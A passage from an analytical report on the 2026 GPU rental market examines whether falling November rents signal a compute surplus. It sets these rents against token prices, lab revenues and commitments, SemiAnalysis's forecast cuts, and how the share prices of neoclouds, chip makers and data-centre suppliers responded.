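Servers can also go unrented, however, because there is no data centre to put them in. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warns that chip supply may grow faster than data centres can install the chips. In that case servers pile up in warehouses while rents stay high, because a machine without power can't be rented out. The companies that bought the servers lose money, and customers still can't find enough GPUs.

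US export controls may also have left some servers unsold. New rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres across Southeast Asia, and EconoTimes reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four countries there. The Information's summary doesn't link the unsold servers to those shipments, though.

The start-ups' spare machines are easier to interpret, because companies that had hoarded GPUs would have some sitting idle. One broker expects AI companies to rent out more of their servers between training runs. A start-up with 3,000 GPUs that trains for eight months of the year could add an average of 1,000 GPUs to the rental market over the year without anyone buying a new chip. That would push rents down, but the start-up might want all 3,000 back for its next model.

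### New supply in a market that had barely traded

SemiAnalysis thinks contract rents fell in November because owners finally had GPUs to offer on contracts shorter than three years and buyers could bargain, 华尔街见闻 reported. Such contracts had hardly traded for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't think weaker demand caused the fall.

The new supply comes from three sources. An Nvidia programme with partners including Firmus, SharonAI and GMI is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short-term contracts. About 300 megawatts previously rented to overseas customers need new tenants because of US export rules. As a rough guide to scale, SemiAnalysis usually assumes about 48,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts.

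| Source of supply | Power | GB300s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's partner programme | Over 600 megawatts | About 290,000 |
| SpaceX | 3 gigawatts | About 1.4 million |
| Freed by US export rules | About 300 megawatts | About 140,000 |

Not all of this will reach the rental market. SpaceX uses many GPUs itself, its 3 gigawatts will presumably open in stages, and the capacity freed by the export rules may include other chips. But even the roughly 430,000 from the two smaller sources would be a lot for a market where a handful of deals had been setting rental prices.

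The account convincingly explains why rents fell in November. If the October rent came from a few desperate buyers, most customers would never have paid it, and we can infer little about demand from a 10% fall. The account also fits the timing, since buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027.

But new supply isn't evidence against a surplus, because a surplus comes from supply growing faster than demand. 华尔街见闻 describes SpaceX as building first and expecting customers to follow, which is how the telecoms companies built their networks. Nvidia's guarantees may encourage the same thing, because a neocloud with a guaranteed minimum income can build before it has found tenants. 中财网 puts Nvidia's commitments to support cloud customers at up to $118 billion. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rental deals, so it benefits from a market with more short contracts.

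The capacity freed by the export rules is different, because it became available when a government barred some of the people who wanted to rent it, not because anyone misjudged demand in the usual way. That can lower rents once, as owners find new tenants for 300 megawatts of GPUs, but it gives no reason to expect further falls.

### Small clusters got cheaper, and large ones may not have

Elon Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that an average contract rent hides two different markets. He had made the same point a week earlier, on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, some tightly connected clusters were getting significantly more expensive, and SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising.

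Such a split may arise because start-ups' spare servers are scattered in small blocks. Reselling them adds to the supply of small clusters but does almost nothing for a lab that needs 10,000 linked GPUs. SpaceX's price cut was also for small clusters.

Musk's figure for SpaceX's average rent is weak support, though. Google's contract, agreed in June, was due to start in late 2026 at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, while Tunguz calculated that SpaceX had so far received an average of $2.44. Once Google starts paying, the average rises even if every new customer gets a lower price than in October.

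SpaceX also both rents out GPUs and seeks to rent them, so it benefits if customers believe that large, fast clusters are scarce, but it also wants more GPUs for itself. 自由時報's *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026) reports that on 5 December Musk publicly asked for computing capacity to run Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, so that all the unrented capacity at its Colossus 2 data centre could go to training. According to IT之家, he would accept only GB300s that were already running, with adequate software and physical security.

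A public appeal like this takes little effort and makes chips look scarce, but it probably also reflects a real need. A company that only wanted to push rents up wouldn't have to name the chip it was looking for. The appeal is also consistent with SpaceX's search for new H200 tenants, since the H200s would become available only in 2027 and the GB300 is much better at running large models.

It fits less well with another report. Faisal, again citing The Information, says Anthropic recently took over excess capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought, "presumably at a steep discount". If so, SpaceX went from having too much of one kind of capacity to urgently needing another within a few weeks. Differences in chips, locations and start dates could explain that, and it would be typical of a market in which the total number of GPUs is a poor guide to whether a particular customer can find what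 it needs.

The best check on Musk's claim is the 20,000 GB300s on offer from February. That is four times the cluster size at which he says rents start to rise, and buyers were already bargaining over them. Either the GPUs are spread over several sites, or large clusters were scarce in December and will be less scarce by spring. We can't tell which from Gavin Baker's remark that even 1,024 GPUs were hard to find at a premium, because a customer who needs GPUs today can't use a cluster that opens in February.

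### How much is due in 2027?

November's price falls came before most of the new supply. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. These totals include more than Nvidia's GPUs, and part of the increase comes from Google's growing shipments of its own chips.

On these figures, growth in yearly shipments slows from 61% to 43%, but each year's chips add to those already running. If all the chips shipped in 2025 and 2026 are still working, they total 26.4 million, and the 2027 shipments would increase that total by 88%.

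Newer chips also do more work. In the supercomputers that Epoch AI studied, performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 2027 chips would raise total computing power about 2.6-fold. This estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out chips from before 2025 and assumes that every new chip is running by the end of the year.

If demand for computing doubled in 2027 while capacity grew 2.6-fold, the effect on rents would depend on ε, the percentage by which customers increase their use when rents fall by 1%. If ε is 1, the rent for a given amount of computing would fall by 25%, and a B200 that rented for $8.92 would rent for about $6.70. If ε is 0.5, it would rent for about $5.10. If ε is 0.2, the rent would fall by 75% to about $2.20, which is less than the $2.83 that a new B200 needs to earn. If demand tripled instead, rents would rise.

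The planned shipments could produce a glut in 2027, but only if demand grows much more slowly than capacity and customers rent little extra compute when rental prices fall. EconoTimes reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said chipmakers projected more chips than his company expected to use. His statement is notable because OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of compute, but a large buyer also has an interest in suppliers worrying about their sales.

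### The tests for overcapacity, applied to November

Rents were well above full cost, which is strong evidence against a surplus, at least for short rentals. Ornn's B200 rent was $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months before, and it would have to fall by another 68% before a buyer paying $70,000 per B200 failed to cover full cost. 中财网 says that cloud companies can recover the cost of their chips in about nine months. That is correct if 85% of hours are rented and the company pays about $48,000 for an installed B200, as the largest buyers may.

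Contract rents exceed full cost by a smaller margin, but still a comfortable one on average. A 10% cut to July's $6.75 rent for a GB300 on a short contract leaves about $6.08. The full cost of a GB300 is only about $3.66, even if it costs a third more to install than a B200. Of the reported falls, only the 30 to 40% cuts on some long leases could bring rents close to full cost.

The breadth of the fall is mixed evidence. Two generations of chips fell from their peak prices, as they would in a surplus. But EconoTimes found that only the B300 fell in the week to 28 November, while the B200 rose 4.7%, the H200 14.7% and the H100 2.1%. Ordinary ageing can't explain this either, because the B300 is the newest of the four. Its premium over the B200 shrank from about 27% to 14% that week, most likely because customers expected B300s to become easier to get, as EconoTimes also suggests.

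Contract and spot rents fell together, which points towards a surplus, but the evidence is weaker because contract rents had risen so much first. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports Silicon Data's finding that in November the B200's spot rent was 28% higher than in May, its 12-month contract rent 22% higher and its 24-month rent 14% higher. If B200 contracts also lost 10% in November, the 12-month rent in October must have been about 36% above May's, and the November fall reversed roughly two-fifths of that increase.

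It is too early to apply the test of duration, because a surplus should keep rents down for several quarters and by early December the fall had lasted less than two months. The B300's rent fell 24% in about six weeks. Ageing at 28% a year would have lowered it by less than 4% in that time, so age alone does not explain the fall. But the B200's rent fell even faster in June, and that fall reversed within a month.

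There is almost no data on utilisation. Start-ups were reselling idle hours, and SpaceX had unrented capacity at Colossus 2 but wanted it for its own training. TechCrunch found the rental indices holding fairly steady, but Faisal notes that they mostly cover neoclouds and leave out much of what hyperscalers do. A hyperscaler could give idle GPUs to its own researchers without this showing up in any rental index.

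The evidence from orders leans towards a surplus. Server sellers were cutting prices and delivering faster, and The Information described unsold stock. That would mean demand had fallen short only if buyers no longer wanted the servers, not if they wanted them but lacked the money, space or permission to use them.

The evidence from renewals is mixed. Start-ups that sublet their servers without renting replacements are a sign of surplus. Anthropic seems instead to be moving to newer machines. It gave up H200s but reportedly took over other capacity from SpaceX. It is also due to get a 401-megawatt data centre in Kentucky, for which the developer TeraWulf was planning a $5 billion bond sale, according to a headline on the site that published Faisal. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, a site of that size could hold about 190,000 GB300s, nearly four times as many GPUs as Anthropic was returning.

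SpaceX also had an unusually high risk of losing a customer. Most large clusters are rented on take-or-pay contracts of four or five years, but according to Anthropic's November share prospectus, the fixed periods on some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. That gave SpaceX a reason to cut its prices before other providers did, and before the next generation of Nvidia chips arrives in large numbers.

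The 50,000 H200s are less than a quarter of the more than 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic leased at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May. If Anthropic returns most of the others in the spring without renting newer chips elsewhere, that would be far better evidence of a surplus than the price falls of November.

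## Why did GPU rents rise while the price of using AI fell?

One GPU could produce far more tokens per hour than before, which made each token cheaper to produce. AI labs passed part of that saving on to customers through lower prices, and use grew so fast that GPUs stayed scarce and rents rose. By autumn, though, businesses were spending only slightly more each month, and high rents will be hard to sustain if that continues.

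Writing for the news site Axios on 30 November 2026, Phillips compared GPU rents from Silicon Data with token prices from Ramp, which provides payment cards and pays bills for businesses. Phillips concluded that the AI industry's economics were "underwater" and getting worse. We can't tell that from the two prices alone. Rents are charged by the hour and token prices by the piece of text, so we also need to know how many tokens a GPU produces in an hour.

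### How far each price moved

The average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Over roughly the same six months, the B200's spot rent on Ornn's index almost tripled, from $2.31 to $6.75. These dates exaggerate the contrast, because token prices peaked for the year in March, when B200 rents were close to their low. But both trends continued into October. Ramp's lead economist reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) that the token price had dropped another 21% in a month, and the B200's rent reached $8.77 on 20 October.

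Ramp tracks the effective price, which is what businesses pay divided by the tokens they use, and it can be far below the list price. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Nishball and colleagues estimated that agents using it paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens. An agent reads about 300 tokens for every one it writes, and more than 90% of what it reads is text Anthropic has already processed. Anthropic stores the results and charges only $0.50 per million tokens to reuse them.

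The average can therefore fall without anyone cutting prices. At those list prices, if the share of an agent's reading that is stored rises from 91% to 95%, the average drops 18%, from about $0.99 to $0.81.

Customers also switched to cheaper models. The labs' most advanced models fell from a peak of 53% of tokens in August to 45% in September, but still accounted for about two-thirds of spending. Their tokens were therefore about 2.6 times as expensive as the rest, so the switch would have lowered the average price by only about 7%. Most of the fall must have come from price cuts and stored text.

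Ramp's sample probably exaggerates the fall in price a little. Its spending figures cover more than 70,000 businesses, according to TechInformed, but at least some of its token data come from a tool for managing AI bills. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* that Ramp developed the tool with about 1,300 businesses and says it can cut monthly spending by 12%. Businesses that want such a tool are probably quicker than others to switch to cheap models.

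### When cheaper tokens cover a higher rent

For a company that rents a GPU and sells what it produces,

revenue per GPU-hour = tokens per hour × price per token

Suppose a B200 produced 4 million tokens an hour in March. The table uses Ramp's token prices and Ornn's rents, and varies only the number of tokens.

| Case | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Revenue per hour | Rent per hour | Left over |
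|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 million | $1.15 | $4.60 | $2.31 | $2.29 |
| September, same output | 4 million | $0.68 | $2.72 | $6.75 | −$4.03 |
| September, output doubled | 8 million | $0.68 | $5.44 | $6.75 | −$1.31 |
| September, output up fivefold | 20 million | $0.68 | $13.60 | $6.75 | $6.85 |

The company covers its rent in September if the GPU produces about 10 million tokens an hour, 2.5 times as many as in March. For rent to take the same share of revenue as before, output has to rise about fivefold.

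Better software and newer chips can produce gains of that size. Nishball and colleagues tested a B300 running an open model from DeepSeek and found that three software improvements raised its output from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. They also found that, with the best set-up on each chip, the newer GB300 produced 17 times as many tokens as an H100, and 32 times as many with a more compact number format that the H100 doesn't support directly. Owning a GB300 costs about 70% more than owning an H100, so even the smaller gain cuts the cost of a token by about 90%.

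A lab that replaced its H100s with GB300s in 2026 could easily have paid the higher rent while charging less per token. A lab that already had Blackwell chips in March would have gained much less, because it was probably using most of the software improvements by then. Labs also use many GPUs for training, which brings in no immediate revenue. If half of a lab's GPUs are training, revenue from the other half has to cover the rent on all of them, so the required 10 million tokens become 20 million.

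On the other hand, labs rent most of their GPUs on long contracts at older rents, so the table is a better description of the next GPU a lab rents than of its average one. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in the months before May. The cost of running them therefore fell from 62 cents per dollar of revenue to less than 30, even though rents were rising.

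### Why labs cut prices during a shortage

The labs' price cuts are still odd, given that compute was scarce. In May, Nishball and colleagues argued that competition would not reduce the labs' profits, because customers would pay extra for the best model and no lab had enough compute to serve everyone.

Falling prices over the summer weakened the argument. Fortune (2026) reported in September that since 1 August, OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% to 48 cents per million tokens, and Anthropic's had fallen 22% to 90 cents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery that quarter to "aggressive price cuts". A lab that has already committed to pay for a cluster has good reason to cut prices when the cluster opens, because serving one more customer on it costs very little.

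Anthropic's own price cuts were probably fairly small. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A 22% cut on everything Anthropic sold in August and September would have lowered it by nearly $3 billion. Much of Anthropic's revenue may come from subscriptions, whose price doesn't depend on tokens, and much of the fall in Ramp's figure may come from stored text and cheaper models.

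Phillips also blames cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used them, but it counts businesses that pay for services routing requests to many models, so it would miss a company that runs an open model on rented GPUs. Even so, open models probably took few customers directly from the big labs. They may matter more because customers could switch to them, which limits what the labs can charge for simpler work.

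A stronger threat is SpaceX's AI unit, which has a lot of its own compute. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for its products rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects the unit to push prices down further.

### Are businesses still spending more?

GPU rents depend on what customers spend on AI, and among businesses on Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian told Phillips that "the most AI-pilled companies are slowing down their spends the fastest".

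Ramp's figures only partly support this. Among the top 1% of spenders, the typical business spent $7,976 per employee in July and $7,205 in August, a fall of 9.7%. Ramp warned that engineers take holidays in August and that the figures for this small group are volatile. By October the typical business in the group was spending $10,200 per employee, up 9% in a month. Spending in the top 10% was roughly flat at $801 per employee, and the median business spent $16.32.

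But total AI spending on Ramp rose only 1.65% in October. If the biggest customers had all increased their spending by 9%, the total should have risen by around 7%. So some of the very largest customers were probably holding their spending flat or cutting it, which would fit what Kharazian told Phillips.

A rise of 1.65% a month is about 22% a year. By comparison, businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, then questioned whether the spending was worth it.

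In the middle of the year, SemiAnalysis estimated that the heaviest customers brought in most of the labs' revenue and were at "very little risk" of cutting back in 2026. That looks mostly right, since there is little sign of a general cut. But data-centre builders were counting on rapid growth, which requires customers to keep increasing their spending.

New kinds of use are growing from a small base. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though their spending had fallen since its summer peak. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian expects support teams to favour cheap, fast models, so they may use many tokens without adding much revenue.

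Many investors also expect agents to work around the clock without supervision. If they already did so on a large scale, weekends' share of use would be growing. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of the week's tokens instead fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. If use were spread evenly, each day's share would be 14.3%.

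The rents of 2026 therefore didn't depend on agents working all weekend. Agents still matter, because one that an engineer starts on Tuesday morning can use a great many tokens by the afternoon. If agents that work all weekend become common, they will add to demand, though at first they could use GPUs that are less busy on Sundays.

### The labs' revenue and commitments

Revenue at the two largest labs grew by nearly half in the third quarter. The OpenAI figures in the table come from reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

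| Lab | Revenue, second quarter | Revenue, third quarter | Growth | Operating loss, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion | Nearly 50% | $10.9 billion |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share on some channels.

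Anthropic was growing more slowly than before. Its revenue had risen 144% in the second quarter, and in dollars it added about $5.4 billion in the third quarter after adding about $6.8 billion in the second. OpenAI then nearly stopped growing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. (Landymore gives a larger operating loss for the quarter, $13.5 billion.)

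Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who weren't spending more. The model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain what happened in October. Still, even if annualised revenue stays flat at $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, which could be 25% more than in the third. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing fast and it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

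High rents were already cutting into Anthropic's profits. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, and blamed the loss mainly on compute from short-term deals, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the short-term bill at about $5 billion, or 29% of operating expenses. If that compute had been 11% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic still had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19%.

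Anthropic has responded by committing to far more compute for longer. At the time of the filing, it had $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. It also expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, that sum would come to about $90 billion a year.

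Anthropic can pay for a while without growing, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September and raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. Eventually, it will need customers to spend much more.

These commitments make income safer for the companies that signed them, but they could lower rents for everyone else. Anthropic expects its own long-term capacity to replace its short-term deals. At $6 per GPU-hour, $5 billion rents about 380,000 GPUs for a quarter, so the short-term market would lose a very large customer.

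### More tokens or more dollars?

In the nineteenth century the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase total coal use, because they would make steam power cheaper and people would find enough new uses for it to outweigh the coal saved. Applied to AI, the argument is that cheaper tokens lead people to use so many more of them that demand for GPUs rises.

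Phillips replies that investors need "AI dollars" rather than tokens. Both sides can be right, because they are counting different things.

If the price of a token falls by 41%, customers have to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can make up for falling prices if use grows faster than prices decline. That condition is slightly too weak, because after a 50% price cut, use has to grow by 100% to keep revenue the same.

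Ramp's October figures allow a rough test. The token price fell 21% and spending rose 1.65%, which implies that businesses used about 29% more tokens. Use grew enormously for a single month, and nearly all of the growth went into making up for lower prices. (The estimate is rough because Ramp's total also includes subscriptions and some spending on GPUs.)

Demand for GPUs rose that month if tokens per GPU-hour improved by less than 29%, and it seems very likely that they did. So Jevons's argument probably held for GPU-hours in October. But if customers need more GPU-hours and spend about the same, a lab has less revenue to pay for each hour. It can cover the difference from its profits or its investors' money for a time, as OpenAI has been doing.

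*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects buyers to spend $392 billion on AI chips in 2026. To recover that over five years with a 10% return, the owners need about $103 billion a year, before paying for buildings, power or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $108 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Other companies also pay for AI, and hyperscalers earn money from chips they use in search and advertising, so the two labs don't have to cover the whole cost. But the $627 billion of chips that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 would require another $165 billion a year, and selling more tokens will help cover that only if customers spend more in total.

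### SemiAnalysis's forecast cut

On 13 November, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips after 2026, 11 days after its previous update. The old figures for 2027 and 2029 in the table are calculated from the size of the cuts.

| Year | Old forecast | New forecast | Cut to forecast | Growth on previous year, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $392 billion | $392 billion | Almost none | |
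| 2027 | About $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

The 28% is the difference between two forecasts for 2028. In the new forecast, spending still rises every year, and in 2030 it is more than twice the 2026 figure. Some reports confuse a lower forecast with a decline. 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* has the headline figure right but wrongly reports a 17% fall in chip shipments between 2026 and 2030. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for the total area of processor silicon over those years by 17%, and the yearly amount still grows quickly.

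SemiAnalysis gave three reasons for cutting its forecast of 2030 spending on AI accelerators. The labs added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, so it lowered its forecast of their income and assumed they would buy only as much compute as they could realistically afford. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious, especially about projects without a hyperscaler as the customer. The November elections in the United States delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The slower revenue and tighter financing mattered more than the delays, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

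The change is striking because SemiAnalysis had been among the most confident about the labs' revenue, and had written in May that demand for tokens would far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future. Even after the cut, it was more optimistic than most forecasters. Part of its reasoning was that average market expectations decide which projects can raise money, even if those expectations are too gloomy.

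The cut in forecast spending implies a smaller cut in compute, because SemiAnalysis also expects chips to get cheaper. It lowered its 2030 forecast for spending by 40%, but its forecast for processor silicon by only 15%. It expects spending to grow 21% in 2028 and 5% in 2029, while the area of silicon grows 80% and 57%. Buyers would therefore pay about a third less for the same area of silicon in each of those years than in the year before. Companies that bought chips at 2026 prices would then have to compete with owners who paid much less.

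## What do share prices show when compute prices move?

Share prices reflect the profit investors expect over many years, while GPU rents reflect what compute costs now. In 2026 the two often moved in opposite directions. Thoelcke (2026), in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*, reported that CoreWeave and Nebius lost about half their value in the month to 6 November, as B200 rents were reaching a record. Falling AI shares are therefore weak evidence that customers already have too many GPUs. They are better evidence that investors doubt that the next round of building will be profitable or that companies can raise the money for it.

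### From a rent to a share price

Shareholders own whatever is left after a company has paid its lenders. In simple form,

value of the shares = income in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + income in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + … − debt

where income is what the company earns after running costs but before interest, and r is the yearly return investors want.

Suppose a neocloud expects to earn $1 billion a year for ten years and nothing after that. At a 10% return, that income is worth $6.1 billion today. The business loses 3% of its value if it earns 20% less in the first year only, and 20% if it earns 20% less in all ten years.

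Debt makes the value of the shares move much more than the value of the business. If the neocloud owes $4.6 billion, its shares are worth about $1.5 billion. The bad first year then reduces the value of the shares by 12%, and ten bad years reduce it by 80%.

These figures assume that every GPU's rent changes at once. If 90% of the GPUs are on contracts that outlast the bad year, shareholders lose only about 1%. CoreWeave's contracts average about five years, so a few weeks of lower spot rents should hardly affect its share price. When its shares fall 11% in a day, investors are probably reacting to something larger, such as a change in the rents they expect after its contracts end, its customers' ability to pay, or its borrowing costs.

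### Who should lose and who should gain

Neoclouds with short contracts and a lot of debt should suffer first when GPU rents fall. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis expected rising rents to help providers that had short contracts, many H100s or new capacity opening soon. Those same providers have the most to lose if rents fall.

Nvidia and other chip makers are exposed less directly. They lose if customers respond to lower rents by ordering fewer chips, and the drop in orders may take a year or more to affect revenue.

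Companies that rent compute should gain when rents fall. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, so a 10% fall in those rents would have saved it about $500 million, nearly as much as its operating loss. But it has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future compute, and lower rents would help a rival that had waited to commit.

The effect on each company also depends on why rents are falling.

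| Type of company | Supply grows | Demand for AI weakens | Borrowing gets more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds | Lose | Lose | Lose, especially with a lot of debt |
| Chip makers | Lose later, if orders fall | Lose | Lose, if customers can't fund orders |
| AI labs | Gain | Lose | Lose, if they need new money |
| Businesses that use AI | Gain a little | Little change | Lose a little |

The last column covers borrowing costs alone, which can push shares down without any fall in rents. Neoclouds lose in all three cases, so you can't tell from their shares which one is happening. The labs' shares are more useful, because the labs should gain only if supply is growing. A broad index such as the Nasdaq combines all these companies, which hides the difference.

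### DeepSeek and Nvidia, January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off its market value. Investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips because of R1, DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model. Meta, which buys Nvidia's chips for its own AI, rose about 2% that day. Meta's gain fits a fear about chip orders better than a loss of interest in AI.

But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and had published the low training cost of its underlying model in December. If investors had understood the news at once, Nvidia's shares should have fallen sooner. An analyst measuring R1's effect has to choose the 20th or the 27th as the event date, and the two dates give very different estimates.

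H100 rental prices were already falling and kept falling until October, so a pessimist could have cited them as some evidence that year. But in 2026 customers wanted more GPUs than they could get. Nvidia shares closed at $214.25 on 28 May 2026, about 80% above their price after the DeepSeek fall.

### Rising rents and weak shares in spring 2026

That spring, SemiAnalysis noted that the one-year H100 rent had risen 38% in five months, yet shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their range for the previous 6 to 12 months. SemiAnalysis thought investors still expected an eventual glut and were ignoring the shortage.

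Long contracts are another possible explanation. A company that has already rented out most of its GPUs on five-year contracts gains little when rents rise this year. It also has to pay more for its next servers, because a shortage raises their price too. So investors could have believed everything SemiAnalysis said about rents and still seen little reason to buy the shares.

SemiAnalysis was right about rents. The B200's spot rent rose 77% between late April and 20 October. But *Mitten im Nvidia-Drama* (2026) reports that Nebius's shares opened 22% down on 12 November, at their lowest since April. Somebody who bought them in April because they expected rents to rise had probably made very little by mid-November.

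Shares fell that day because Nebius had delayed some new capacity and raised its investment budget. A delay hurts the company that planned to rent out the GPUs, but it also keeps those GPUs off the market, which supports rental prices. A neocloud's shares can therefore fall on news that makes the shortage worse.

### The dip of May and June

When the H200's rental price fell about 40% in May, BeInCrypto presented the drop as a threat to Nvidia's shares. The same article reported that Wedbush analyst Dan Ives had kept his $300 target for the shares and that the average target among 43 analysts was about $304. Price targets are poor evidence, because analysts seldom change them because of three weeks of rental prices for an older chip.

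The shares of companies that equip data centres are better evidence. Shares in Caterpillar, which sells gas generators to data centres, reached a record on 30 June, nine days after the B200's rent hit its low for the month. Investors either hadn't noticed the dip or didn't think it would last. It didn't last, and the B200's rent was at a new record in July.

### The $4.2 trillion loss

After June the relationship reversed, and shares fell while rents rose. In mid-November many outlets repeated that companies linked to data centres had lost $4.2 trillion of market value since June. Коммерсантъ's *FT* (2026) credits the figure to the Financial Times, and its headline attributes the whole loss to data-centre companies.

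A fuller summary, InternetUA's *Світові промислові та енергетичні компанії втратили $4,2 трлн капіталізації* (2026), shows that the total covers industrial, energy and mining companies worldwide, many of which sell mostly to customers other than data centres. The companies best known for supplying data centres fell furthest. Caterpillar lost 44%, or $214 billion, while the fibre maker Corning and the cooling company Comfort Systems each lost about half its value. The nuclear company Oklo lost 49%.

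The whole group had gained $9.4 trillion in the previous 12 months, so it was still worth about $5.2 trillion more than in mid-2025. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, said investors had wrongly started valuing old industrial companies as if they made chips. If he is right, part of the fall corrected that mistake and had little to do with demand for compute.

Falling rents can't explain the loss, because the B200's spot rent doubled between 21 June and 20 October. InternetUA cites worries that hyperscalers' debt-funded spending won't pay off and that political opposition will stop new data centres.

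The suppliers' order books were still growing. Caterpillar had a record $78 billion of orders, and Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, had twice as many as a year before. Kedrosky warned that in a shortage, customers often try to hold a place in the queue by ordering two or three times what they need. If a developer needs 100 generators and orders 100 from each of three makers, the order books show 300, but the developer cancels the other 200 when the first maker delivers. Record order books are therefore weak evidence against investors' worries about 2028.

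### Credit and elections in the autumn

Tighter credit explains the collapse in neocloud shares before 6 November better than GPU rental prices do. Neoclouds depend on borrowing, and some of them had found it harder to borrow in October.

Their shares also moved sharply on news about financing. On 17 November Colette Kress, then running Nvidia temporarily, called neoclouds "increasingly important" but said Nvidia would look hard at which customers it helped with funding. According to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026), Nvidia rose nearly 5% in after-hours trading, while CoreWeave rose 9%, IREN 10% and Nebius 11%. Nvidia also published its quarterly results that evening, so her remarks weren't the only news. The next day CoreWeave was down more than 6%, according to AktienCheck's *Nvidia dreht den Geldhahn zu* (2026).

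The November elections also hit suppliers' shares. Dziurko (2026), in *$2.5T has been wiped from US stocks*, compared the falls on 5 November, two days after the vote. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon lost between 2% and 4%. Nvidia lost 7.5%, the power-equipment maker GE Vernova 12%, the memory maker Micron 14% and AMD 15%. Dziurko argues that suppliers fell further because they depend on cloud companies' spending continuing to grow, while cloud companies can cut that spending if conditions change.

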